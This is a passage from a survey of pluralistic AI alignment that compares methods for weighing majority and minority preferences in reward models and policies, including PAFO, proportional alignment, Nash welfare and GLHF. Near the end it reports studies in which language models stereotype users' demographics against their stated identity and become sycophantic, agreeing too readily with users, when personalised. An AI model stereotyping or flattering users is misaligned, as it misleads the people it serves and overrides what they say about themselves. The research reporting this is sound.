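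Minimizing the highest excess loss can also favor the worse model. In another of their examples, slightly adapted here, model P has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 for two groups, and model Q has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. Most people would choose Q, which is far better for one group and barely worse for the other. But suppose a third model has a loss of 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. The lowest achievable losses for the two groups are then 0 and 0.40, so the highest excess loss is 0.50 for P and 0.51 for Q, and the criterion selects P.

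A developer also has to estimate each group's lowest achievable loss. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation* does this by running a separate training procedure for each group. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) presents a method that adapts to different noise levels without knowing them beforehand, and *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) applies excess loss to populations beyond those in the training data. The estimate will be unreliable for a small minority. If a model trained only on the minority's few comparisons predicts new ones poorly, the group's choices will look less predictable than they are, and the developer will mistake avoidable errors for noise.

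Subtracting noise can also excuse problems that a developer caused. Annotators may be inconsistent because their instructions were in a foreign language. Or the 70% group may consist of a larger faction that always chooses A and a smaller one that always chooses B. A prediction of 70% then has no excess loss for the group as a whole, but the smaller faction is outvoted every time.

### Improving one group without harming another

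Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, avoid levelling down by making it a condition that nobody loses. A new model $\theta$ is a *Pareto improvement* on a baseline model if

$$U_\theta(g)\ge U_{\text{base}}(g)\ \text{ for every group } g,$$

with a strict improvement for at least one. $U(g)$ is a group's utility, which they define as the negative of the reward model's loss on its choices. A model that allows no further improvement of this kind is Pareto efficient, and the paper calls this state *Pareto fairness*.

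PAFO trains personalised reward models, which receive a user's identity and examples of their past preferences along with each prompt. It first trains a model on everyone's data, and this model mostly learns the majority's preferences. It then trains a separate copy of the model further on each minority's data. Finally, it combines these specialists by *distillation*, training a single student model to reproduce the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives for each preference pair. The student also learns from the original choices. Developers need group labels only during training, because the finished model infers a user's preferences from their history.

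Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on two sets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15 of 100 users with the least common preferences. In DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles of answer. Three styles, including "literature" and "entertainment", had 5% of the users each, and these users formed the minority. The table gives the reward models' accuracy.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
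|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| Personalised | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Personalised, extra weight for minority | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

Most of the minority's gain over the ordinary model came from personalisation, and PAFO added about five points on both datasets. In DSP, simply giving the minority more weight lowered the majority's score by two points, while PAFO did not lower it compared with the personalised model. In Personal-LLM, PAFO's lead over reweighting was small. The minority made only 300 test choices, so the difference between 73.33% and 75.00% is five choices.

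On DSP, whether PAFO meets the definition depends on the baseline. Compared with the personalised model, PAFO improved accuracy for both minority and majority. Compared with the ordinary reward model, it raised the minority's accuracy by 43 points but lowered the majority's by 0.04. That loss is almost certainly due to chance, but it would disqualify the model under a strict reading of the definition. The table also combines several groups in each column, so gains for two of the three minority styles could hide a loss for the third.

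When groups' preferences conflict, the Pareto condition favours whatever model the developer starts with. In the 80–20 example, the majority chooses A 90% of the time and the minority 10%. If one reward model has to make the same prediction for everyone, any prediction between 10% and 90% is Pareto efficient, because changing it would help one group and hurt the other. A developer who starts with a model that predicts 89% could therefore never move it towards the minority. Similarly, a chatbot that leaves out the Pell Grant could not start mentioning it to everyone if well-off users found this even slightly annoying, and a chatbot that already mentions it could not stop, because that would hurt low-income students.

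## Should influence be proportional to a group's size?

Suppose 80% of people always prefer answer A and 20% always prefer answer B. RLHF with a weak KL penalty almost never gives B. The worst-group criterion gives B half the time, and would do so even if only 1% of people wanted it. A proportional rule gives B 20% of the time, so the minority has some influence but not a veto. Parliaments elected by proportional representation work similarly, but they have many seats to divide at once. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so it has to give different groups their preferred answer on different occasions.

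Proportionality also makes the result less sensitive to small changes in support. If a handful of annotators raise support for A from 49% to 51%, majority rule switches every answer from B to A, while a proportional policy raises A's share of answers by two percentage points.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, turn this idea into a formal requirement. They define a group as everyone who has the same favourite answer to a prompt. If a share $w_k$ of people like answer $y_k$ best, *population-proportional alignment* requires

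$$\pi(y_k)\ge\alpha\,w_k\quad\text{for every answer } y_k$$

With $\alpha=1$, the policy's probabilities equal the group shares, because both add up to one. With $\alpha=0.5$, a group with a 20% share gets its favourite at least 10% of the time. The requirement is weak, since it allows any $\alpha$ above zero and lets $\alpha$ vary between populations. A policy that gave each favourite a one-in-a-million chance would pass, so the size of $\alpha$ matters more than whether a method passes.

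The companion requirement, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. No matter how its members vote, the probability of their favourite must not exceed $\gamma_1w_k+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to one. Only a group that includes everybody can therefore push its favourite to 100%. If both constants are one half, a 20% group can't push its favourite above 60%.

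Without a KL penalty, RLHF and Nash learning violate both requirements. RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda count, and Nash learning always gives the answer that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one. Groups that prefer a different answer never get it.

Under both methods, people can also gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose 30% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda count, so RLHF always gives A. If the 45% falsely put A last, RLHF always gives B instead. For Nash learning, suppose 34.3% of people favour A, 32.3% favour B and 33.3% favour C, and each group is split evenly over the other two answers. If everyone answers honestly, the policy always gives A. If C's supporters all claim to prefer B to A, the majorities form a cycle, and C's probability rises from zero to 94%.

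A KL penalty keeps $\alpha$ above zero in RLHF, because every answer the starting model might give keeps some probability, but $\alpha$ can be too small to matter in practice. For example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, an 80–20 vote for A leaves B with about one answer in a million, and $\alpha$ is about 0.000005.

### Random dictatorship

*Random dictatorship*, a rule from social choice theory, meets both requirements perfectly. For each answer, it draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite. It picks a group's favourite with probability equal to the group's share, so $\alpha=1$. Lying can't help, because a person's report has no effect unless they are drawn, and then they get whatever they reported.

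As with the worst-group criterion, anonymous comparisons may not contain enough information to carry out this rule. Kim and colleagues give an example of two populations that produce the same data:

| | One-third each ABC, BAC, CAB | Two-thirds ABC, one-third CBA |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 67% | 67% |
| A beats C | 67% | 67% |
| B beats C | 67% | 67% |
| Share whose favourite is A | 33% | 67% |
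| Share whose favourite is B | 33% | 0% |
| Share whose favourite is C | 33% | 33% |

Random dictatorship should choose B a third of the time in the first population and never in the second, but the comparisons could have come from either population.

The form of the data makes proportional influence hard to achieve. If a developer recorded each annotator's favourite answer, it could train the policy to imitate those favourites, because the usual imitation loss is lowest when a model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. Full rankings would also work, though they show an annotator's favourite only among the answers that annotator saw.

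### Estimating shares from comparisons

Kim and colleagues instead work out which shares are possible. Everyone whose favourite is $y_i$ prefers it to each of the other answers, so the group can't be larger than the answer's worst result:

$$w_i\le u_i=\min_{y\neq y_i}P(y_i\succ y)$$

The policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to this ceiling:

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

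In the table, A's worst result is 67%, and B and C each have a worst result of 33%. These ceilings add up to 133%, so the policy scales them down and chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. In both populations, every group gets at least three-quarters of its share. The drawback is that the policy still chooses B a quarter of the time in the second population, where B is nobody's favourite.

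The guaranteed $\alpha$ is one divided by the sum of the ceilings, so a developer can calculate it from the data. With two answers, the ceilings add up to one and the policy is exactly proportional. With more answers, the guarantee can be weak. If every comparison among 20 answers splits 50–50, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the policy gives each answer 5% of the time, even if half the population has the same favourite and the other half ranks it last. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can guarantee more than $2/K$ for every population, where $K$ is the number of answers. Their method always guarantees at least that much, because the ceilings of any two answers add up to at most one.

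The method limits manipulation with both constants equal to one half, and the actual limit is often tighter. A 20% group whose favourite has a ceiling of 40% can get it chosen at most a third of the time. These limits assume that people care only about how often they get their favourite.

A more serious weakness is that the policy depends on how many versions of each answer are on the list. The next table returns to the 80–20 population and assumes people are evenly split between versions of the same answer.

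| Answers on the list | Ceiling for each A | Ceiling for each B | Minority's answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, one B | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| One A, ten versions of B | 80% | 20% | 71% |
| Ten versions of A, one B | 50% | 20% | 4% |

Random dictatorship would give the minority 20% in every row. The problem in the last row is more likely, because language models tend to produce many variations on the prevailing view.

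Some developers may want to favour the majority's choice without silencing everyone else. No rule can both guarantee every group a share and always give the answer that wins every majority vote. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, here called $\tau$, that moves between the two:

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i\,e^{\tau u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\tau u_j}}$$

At $\tau=0$ this is the original policy. In the three-answer example, A's probability rises from 50% to 58% at $\tau=1$ and to 97% at $\tau=10$. In the limit of large $\tau$, the policy always gives the answer with the highest ceiling, which is the majority winner whenever there is one.

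### Films, colours and chatbot answers

The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating dataset. The team drew 100,000 comparisons from the rankings and measured each policy's win rate, which is how often people preferred its recommendation to a random film. RLHF had a win rate of 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%, but both had an $\alpha$ of zero. The proportional policy had an $\alpha$ of 0.49 and a win rate of 59.9%. Raising $\tau$ eventually brought its win rate up to RLHF's and its $\alpha$ down to zero.

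Proportionality was better than the theoretical guarantee, which was about 0.26 for 20 films with an average ceiling of 0.189. Manipulation was also less effective under the new method. With $\tau=1$, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 0.09 percentage points, compared with 1.2 under Nash learning and 6.1 under RLHF.

The language-model tests, which used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters), are less encouraging. In one test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the others, a simulated 80% majority and 20% minority disagreed about expertise (answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student) or style (friendly or unfriendly). The win rates compare the trained model with the same model before training.

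| Test | Win rate, τ = 0 | Win rate, τ = 1 | Win rate, DPO | α, τ = 0 | α, τ = 1 | α, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0% | 85.3% | 84.8% | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

With $\tau=0$, the method was more proportional than DPO in all three tests, but $\alpha$ was far below the values expected from the method's theory. It should be at least 0.2 with ten colours and 1 with two kinds of answer. If the minority was the group that lost out, an $\alpha$ of 0.143 means it got its preferred kind of answer 2.9% of the time instead of 20%, compared with 2.6% under DPO. For style, the figures are 10% with the method and 7.6% under DPO.

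Missing information can't explain the shortfall in the two-group tests, because two-way comparisons are enough to determine the groups' shares exactly in that case. Kim and colleagues point to noise in how GPT-4.1 sorted the trained model's answers into the two kinds. The KL penalty they added to keep the model near its starting point may also have contributed.

### Nash welfare

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, share influence by a different route. They learn a reward function for each party and look for the policy with the highest *Nash welfare*, a product that comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining and has nothing to do with Nash learning:

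$$\max_\pi\;\prod_{m=1}^{M}\big(J_m(\pi)-J_m^{\min}\big)$$

$J_m(\pi)$ is party $m$'s average reward under the policy, and $J_m^{\min}$ is the lowest it could get. Each factor is therefore the party's gain over its worst outcome. If any party gains nothing, the product is zero, so the policy can't leave any party at its worst outcome.

Zhong and colleagues show that each of the $M$ parties gets at least $1/M$ of the largest gain it could have had, provided that the achievable combinations of gains form a convex set. This is because, at the maximum, switching to any other policy multiplies the parties' gains by at most one on average. Switching to one party's ideal policy can therefore multiply that party's gain by at most $M$, even if the others' gains fall to zero.

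This guarantee is the same for every party, whatever its size. If the majority and the minority count as one party each, the model in the 80–20 example gives each answer half the time, as it does under the worst-group criterion. To make influence proportional, a developer has to treat every person as a party, which has the same effect as raising each group's gain to the power of its share. The objective is then $p^{0.8}(1-p)^{0.2}$, where $p$ is the probability of A, and it is highest at $p=0.8$.

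As with regret, adding a constant to a party's rewards changes nothing, so the product avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem with arbitrary scores. Multiplying a party's rewards by ten doesn't change how the policies rank either, because it multiplies every policy's product by the same number.

But this also means that a group gets no extra influence when its members care more. In the Pell Grant example, a model that maximized Nash welfare counted by person would mention the grant in a fifth of answers, whether the students who need it gained 10 units or only 1.

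The method also takes a lot of computation. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, object that it trains the policy on a combined reward and has to retrain it whenever the developer changes how to combine the parties' rewards. They break such problems into steps that each maximise a weighted average of the rewards. A developer that already has a policy for each reward can approximate the best policy for an average by multiplying the policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, with almost no further training.

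### Pairwise calibrated rewards

A developer who has no group labels and no record of who cast each vote can still preserve the vote shares. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted ensemble. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who do. For example, if 30% of annotators prefer the religious reply to the secular one, reward models with 30% of the weight should too. The developer trains one policy per reward model and can then choose a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

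Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with exact vote shares, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. But for approximate calibration, with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, an ensemble of size proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, however many annotators there are.

The team trained one reward model on the vote shares, found where its choices differed from those shares, trained the next model on those errors, and then reset all the weights. They built ensembles of eight models on four datasets, including MultiPref. Two to four models were enough to match the votes on new prompts better than any single model could, and the gains faded after about six.

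The single model was a weak baseline, because Halpern and colleagues count it as always choosing the answer with the higher score. A Bradley–Terry model that correctly predicts a 74–26 split would be scored as if it had predicted 100–0. That treatment suits a policy trained with a very weak KL penalty, but not one with $\beta=1$.

Calibration doesn't guarantee proportional first choices either, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. The two populations in the random dictatorship table show why. If each ranking were a reward model, both ensembles would be perfectly calibrated to the same votes, but B would rank first in a third of the models in one ensemble and in none of the models in the other. A reward model in the ensemble also doesn't have to match any real person, so it could combine one group's views on religion with another group's views on medicine.

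A developer might worry that an ensemble will include an extreme reward model. Halpern and colleagues prove that the developer can remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with annotators far more than the best single one does, and still keep calibration error within a limit. In the 80–20 example, the majority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 20% of the time, and the minority's 80%. If an outlier is any model that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one, the limit is loose enough for the developer to remove the minority's model and leave the minority unrepresented.

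The guarantees also depend on what the ensemble has to preserve. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a few equally weighted rankings can represent many. Suppose ten rankings represent 1,000 people. One requirement is that if 300 people prefer B to A, at least three of the ten rankings must place B above A. For some populations, this cannot be satisfied for every pair at once. A second requirement can always be met. If 300 people rank the same set of answers above all others, at least three of the rankings must do so too, even if those people disagree about the order within the set. The second requirement suits language models because people who want a religious reply may each prefer a different wording.

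### What a proportional lottery costs

Even exact proportionality leaves many people with answers they don't want. In the 80–20 example, each member of the minority gets the answer they don't want 80% of the time, and each member of the majority 20% of the time. A randomly chosen person gets their preferred answer with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$, compared with 80% under majority rule. If the developer knew who was asking, it could avoid much of this loss by giving different users different answers.

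A lottery over favourites can also miss a good compromise. Suppose again that half of people rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, and that everyone likes B nearly as much as their favourite. Random dictatorship never gives B, so everyone gets their last choice half the time. Kim and colleagues' policy gives B a third of the time, but only because its data are consistent with B being some people's favourite. Maximizing Nash welfare always gives B if everyone places it more than halfway up from their worst answer to their best.

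The loss can be much larger with more answers. If 100 people each have a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value one shared answer at 0.9, random dictatorship gives an average value of 0.01, while the shared answer would give 0.9. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the ratio between these averages can grow in proportion to the number of answers, even when people's choices are partly random.

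On some questions, influence should not be proportional to a group's size. If 5% of people prefer a false answer about vaccines, a proportional policy would give that answer to one user in twenty. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues advise against mirroring the population on highly contested or sensitive issues and suggest a neutral answer or, if necessary, a refusal. Somebody then has to decide which questions to exempt from proportionality, and a minority may reasonably suspect that its own view will be left out.

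### Proportional to which population?

Kim and colleagues define a group's share as its share of the evaluators, so an exactly proportional policy reproduces any skew in who the evaluators were. Muslims made up 2% of PRISM's participants, which is more than their share of the US population and far less than their share of the world's. The same dataset therefore gives them too much or too little influence, depending on whom the model is supposed to represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the question of whose preferences a model is aligned to the central welfare question. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the aim as matching the beliefs of a "target population", which leaves the developer to choose the target.

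One option is to measure a group's size by its share of the model's users. Meta did this when it asked for annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI. This suits requests such as wedding toasts, where the user bears most of the consequences, but it gives no influence to people who don't use the technology because they can't afford it or don't trust it.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that influence should go to the people a decision affects. In its system, a jury of personalised reward models chooses among possible answers, and the jury should ideally represent those people. The paper treats how to achieve this as an open research question, and its own test drew jurors at random, with equal numbers from each time period. The people affected also differ from prompt to prompt, so a question about wheelchair access would need a different jury from one about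 mortgage rates.

A third possibility is everyone under a given government, as in citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly chosen members of the public to propose policy. Ideally, each person has the same chance of selection. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that this ideal is unrealistic because many people decline to take part. Organisers can make volunteers' chances as equal as possible, but people who never volunteer have no chance. For a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, it is also unclear which government's population should count.

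Once a developer has chosen a population, it can correct for unequal recruitment by weighting votes. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 5% of the annotators, each member's vote counts four times. This works only for traits that the developer has recorded. It also magnifies mistakes and makes manipulation easier, since someone can control a fifth of the vote by recruiting a twentieth of the annotators.

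## Would giving each group its own answers solve the problem?

Suppose half of a chatbot's users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average welfare of ½, because giving A more often helps one half as much as it hurts the other. A *group-conditioned policy*, which may answer differently according to the user's group, can give each half its favourite and reach an average welfare of 1. Such a policy would also satisfy everyone in the 80–20 population from the previous section.

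To give each group its own answers, the system has to know each user's group, and the members of a group have to want the same thing. Users also belong to several groups, which may favour different answers.

### Comparing each group with its own best policy

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth address the problem of overlapping groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They take distortion, which Gölz and colleagues measured for a whole population, and calculate it separately for each group $k$:

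$$\mathrm{Dist}_k(\pi)=\frac{W_k^*}{W_k(\pi)}$$

$W_k(\pi)$ is the average utility that the group's members get from the policy. $W_k^*$ is the average utility they would get from the best *fixed* policy for that group, which gives all its members the same mix of answers. Both policies must stay within a given KL divergence of the starting model. If the best fixed policy would give the members 0.6 on average and the actual policy gives them 0.5, the group's distortion is 1.2. Distortion can fall below 1 because a group-conditioned policy can give members of the same group different mixes of answers. In the opening example, the distortion for the group "everyone" is ½.

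Each group has its own benchmark, so a group whose members disagree with each other does not count as badly served just because no single answer pleases them all. Group-robust DPO, by contrast, only limits the highest loss, so a group with a lower loss can still be far from the best result it could have had.

If no groups overlapped, a developer could train one policy for each. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to at least three groups, and the model can give her only one answer. Three separately trained policies may give three different answers, and nothing in their training determines which one to use. Training a policy for every combination of groups would resolve the conflict, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of groups grows.

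Overlap between groups can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose three equally large sets of users all want answer A. One group contains sets 1 and 2, and another contains sets 2 and 3. If the policy gives A only to set 2, half of each group is well served, so both groups have a distortion of 2. But only a third of all users are well served, so the distortion for the population is 3. The difference arises because set 2 raises the averages of both groups. A developer can detect this by including "everyone" as one of the groups.

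### One learner per group

Brodkey and colleagues propose a method called *Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback*, or GLHF. It keeps one learner for each group, each with its own mix of answers and its own weight. When a user arrives, the algorithm combines the learners for all the user's groups, giving more influence to those with higher weights. It shows the user two answers, records the choice and updates those learners.

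Suppose there are two possible answers, and a user belongs to two groups whose learners have equal weight. One learner gives A 90% of the time and the other gives it 30% of the time, so the combined policy gives A 60% of the time. If the user chooses B, the algorithm gives B a score of +0.6, which is A's probability, and gives A a score of −0.4, which is B's probability with a minus sign. The learners' average scores are then

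$$0.1\times0.6-0.9\times0.4=-0.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.7\times0.6-0.3\times0.4=+0.3.$$

Both learners shift towards B. The algorithm also lowers the weight of the learner that favoured A and raises the weight of the other. With a learning rate of 0.5, it multiplies the weights by 0.85 and 1.15, so the learner that favoured B now supplies 57.5% of the mixture.

The combined policy's average score is always zero, so gains and losses in weight cancel out. The total weight grows only slightly, when the algorithm adjusts its learning rates. A learner that kept doing better than the combined policy for its own group would gain weight exponentially, which is impossible when the total stays nearly constant. The combined policy must therefore end up serving each group almost as well as the group's own learner does, and each learner comes close to the best fixed policy for its group.

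Brodkey and colleagues prove a limit on how far any fixed policy can beat the final one within a group, measured as the share of comparisons it wins minus the share it loses:

$$\varepsilon_k=8\sqrt{\frac{c}{n_k}}+8\,\frac{c}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the expected number of comparisons from the group. The quantity $c$ grows with the number of possible answers but only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups raises it only slightly. A small group is still at a large disadvantage, because halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons from its members.

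The limit is also loose. For the smallest group in the coffee experiment below, which had about 435 members in each training run, the formula gives a limit of about 2.5 at 95% confidence. The difference between wins and losses cannot exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing for a group of that size.

With unlimited data, each group's distortion is at most $\Delta(\kappa)$, the same bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. No method can guarantee lower distortion if group membership is unrelated to preferences. If almost all the members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit lets the policy always give that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1. The benefit of conditioning on groups therefore depends on how well group membership predicts what members want.

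### Four coffees and a blue sky

The human data for the experiments came from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. After setting aside a sample for choosing groups, Brodkey and colleagues had 3,369 respondents left. They treated the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison per person for training. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with low self-rated coffee expertise, parents, and people who worked from home.

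In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The team combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many training runs.

| Policy | Coffee | Blue sky |
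|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with "everyone" as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group got roughly 93% as much utility under GLHF as it would have from its own best fixed policy, compared with 78% under Nash learning. Serving the subgroups better did not make the outcome worse for the population as a whole, since GLHF also had the lowest overall distortion, at 0.99.

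The untrained policy, which chose each coffee a quarter of the time, did better for the worst-served group than either method that trained one policy for everyone. This is probably because the tastes of older people, women and people with little expertise conflicted with those of the sample as a whole. Only 23% of respondents said they were women. Population-wide training moved the policy towards coffees that most respondents liked and away from those these groups preferred. When Brodkey and colleagues let the policies move further from the starting point, Nash learning did better for the population but worse for all three groups.

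An untrained policy is a good fallback only if all the options are acceptable. Two of the six answers about the sky were false, and the untrained policy gave one of them a third of the time, which helps explain its poor result in that study.

The main tests assumed that people always choose the option they rated higher. $\Delta(\kappa)$ is infinite in that case, so the theory gives no guarantee, but the results were similar when choices were moderately noisy. At $\kappa=4$, distortion in the coffee study was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. When choices were very noisy, one version of GLHF did slightly worse than the untrained policy.

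The researchers chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, and they had already explored the coffee data before choosing. The results therefore show what a developer can gain when groups differ a lot, not what to expect from a typical set of groups. The experiments also didn't include other methods that use group membership, so we can't tell whether GLHF is the best way to use that information.

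### Judging rewards by each group's own history

Brodkey and colleagues' policies choose from a short list of options. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, train language models to write or select answers for different groups. They adapt *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several answers to the same prompt and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. The "group" in its name is this set of answers, not a group of people. Their version, P-GRPO, compares each reward with past rewards for similar users:

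$$A_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R-\text{mean of this set}}{\text{standard deviation of this set}}\qquad A_{\text{P-GRPO}}=\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

$R$ is the answer's reward, $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for preference group $p$, and $A$ determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. Suppose all four answers to a prompt get a reward of 0.5. GRPO gives them all a value of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. With P-GRPO, if rewards for the user's group average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, $A$ is +1 and training reinforces each answer. If they average 0.8 with the same standard deviation, $A$ is −1.5 and training discourages each answer.

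Wang and colleagues' numerical example does not support their argument that GRPO favours majorities. Three groups have success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, and GRPO learns most strongly from the group at 50%. P-GRPO's formula gives the same strengths, because it divides by the same standard deviations. In the paper's formulas, GRPO also doesn't compare different users' rewards, because each set of answers belongs to one user and one prompt.

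The method still improved results in practice. In the main test, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to pick which of four films a MovieLens user watched next. Wang and colleagues sorted users into clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, one cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
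| P-GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| P-GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters, random labels | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

Most of the gain in accuracy depended on grouping similar users together, since it disappeared when the labels were random. The evidence that P-GRPO treats groups more equally is weaker. The gap was smaller with one cluster than with ten, and it widened sharply with 50, probably because some clusters had too few users. The size of the accuracy gain is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy on what appears to be the same test is 63.8% for GRPO and 65.8% for P-GRPO, a lead of two points instead of nearly four.

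AI judges preferred P-GRPO's book reviews to GRPO's 67–75% of the time. But the "preference groups" in that test were star ratings, so the model had learned to write like a one-star or five-star reviewer, not to serve different groups of people. For song descriptions, where the groups were clusters of users, the judges preferred P-GRPO's only 50–56% of the time.

### Guessing who is asking

Both GLHF and P-GRPO assume that the system knows the user's group. A chatbot can ask, but many people would rather not tell a company their religion, income or political views. It can also guess, but that means inferring traits that people never agreed to disclose.

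OpenAI already gives a separate version of ChatGPT to every user it can identify as under 18, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens*. The aim is to protect teenagers, not to match their preferences, but giving each group its own answers would raise the same problem of working out who is asking. According to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's support page, the signals the system uses include the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. The system may classify someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth. To get the ordinary version back, an adult has to give up more privacy by sending a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company.

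A document can prove someone's age, but not that they prefer religious advice or blunt criticism. Language models also make guesses about users without being asked to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that when users had not stated their gender or race, all the models tested inferred it from stereotypes about each group's interests and traits. For some groups, the models kept doing so even after the user had said otherwise. A man who says he is male and then talks about designing clothes may get answers meant for a woman.

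Wrong guesses about a user's group harm some people more than others. Someone whose interests are typical of their group will usually get the answers meant for it, while a member with unusual interests may get another group's answers every time. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see which group the system has put them in, change it, or opt out of personalisation. That would correct many errors, but only for people who notice the setting and are willing to use it.

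### Members of a group differ

Even a correct label gives little information about a particular person. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models predict how 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey answered 55 questions. The models predicted the answers first with no information about the person, and then with a profile of details such as age, education and occupation. The profile improved the predictions of five models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with people's actual answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

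Zhong and colleagues then checked whether the predicted answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's real answers were. With profiles, this was true for 81% of people with GPT-5.1 and 83% with Qwen2.5-72B. When they compared random members of the same group with each other, the figure was about 50%. They call the result "alignment by stereotyping".

A high figure can come from sound reasoning. When a person's group is the only information available, the group's typical answer is often the best guess, and a model that always guessed it would score 100%. The problem arises when a chatbot treats the guess as the person's own view. If 60% of a group prefers religious advice after a bereavement and the chatbot gives it to every member, the other 40% get the wrong answer because of their group, much as a minority does when one policy serves everyone.

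Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation between the user and a chatbot. This made GPT-5.1's predictions less stereotyped but not more accurate. The share of people with overly typical predictions fell from 81% to 32%, but the correlation with their real answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57. These conversations were artificial, though stereotyping also fell in three of four models in a check using 80 real conversations from PRISM.

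A person's past choices are a better source of information than their demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained models to predict individual annotators' judgements and found that demographic details alone were not enough. Once a model could learn from an annotator's earlier judgements, adding demographics did not improve its predictions.

Learning about individuals creates its own problems. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that user profiles and stored memories made them bring up irrelevant personal details, offer a narrower range of views and agree too readily with users. On average, these problems worsened by 46%, 42% and 62% respectively. Using individual histories also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), a study of adapting models to each user's tolerance for toxic language,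 warns that good average results can hide differences between demographic groups.

### Adapting to a group changes more than opinions

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapting a model to a group makes it more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They adapted four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 groups of Americans defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group, they turned survey questions into chat messages and used DPO to train the model to give the group's most popular answers. Groups in the same category, such as men and women, had equal amounts of training data.

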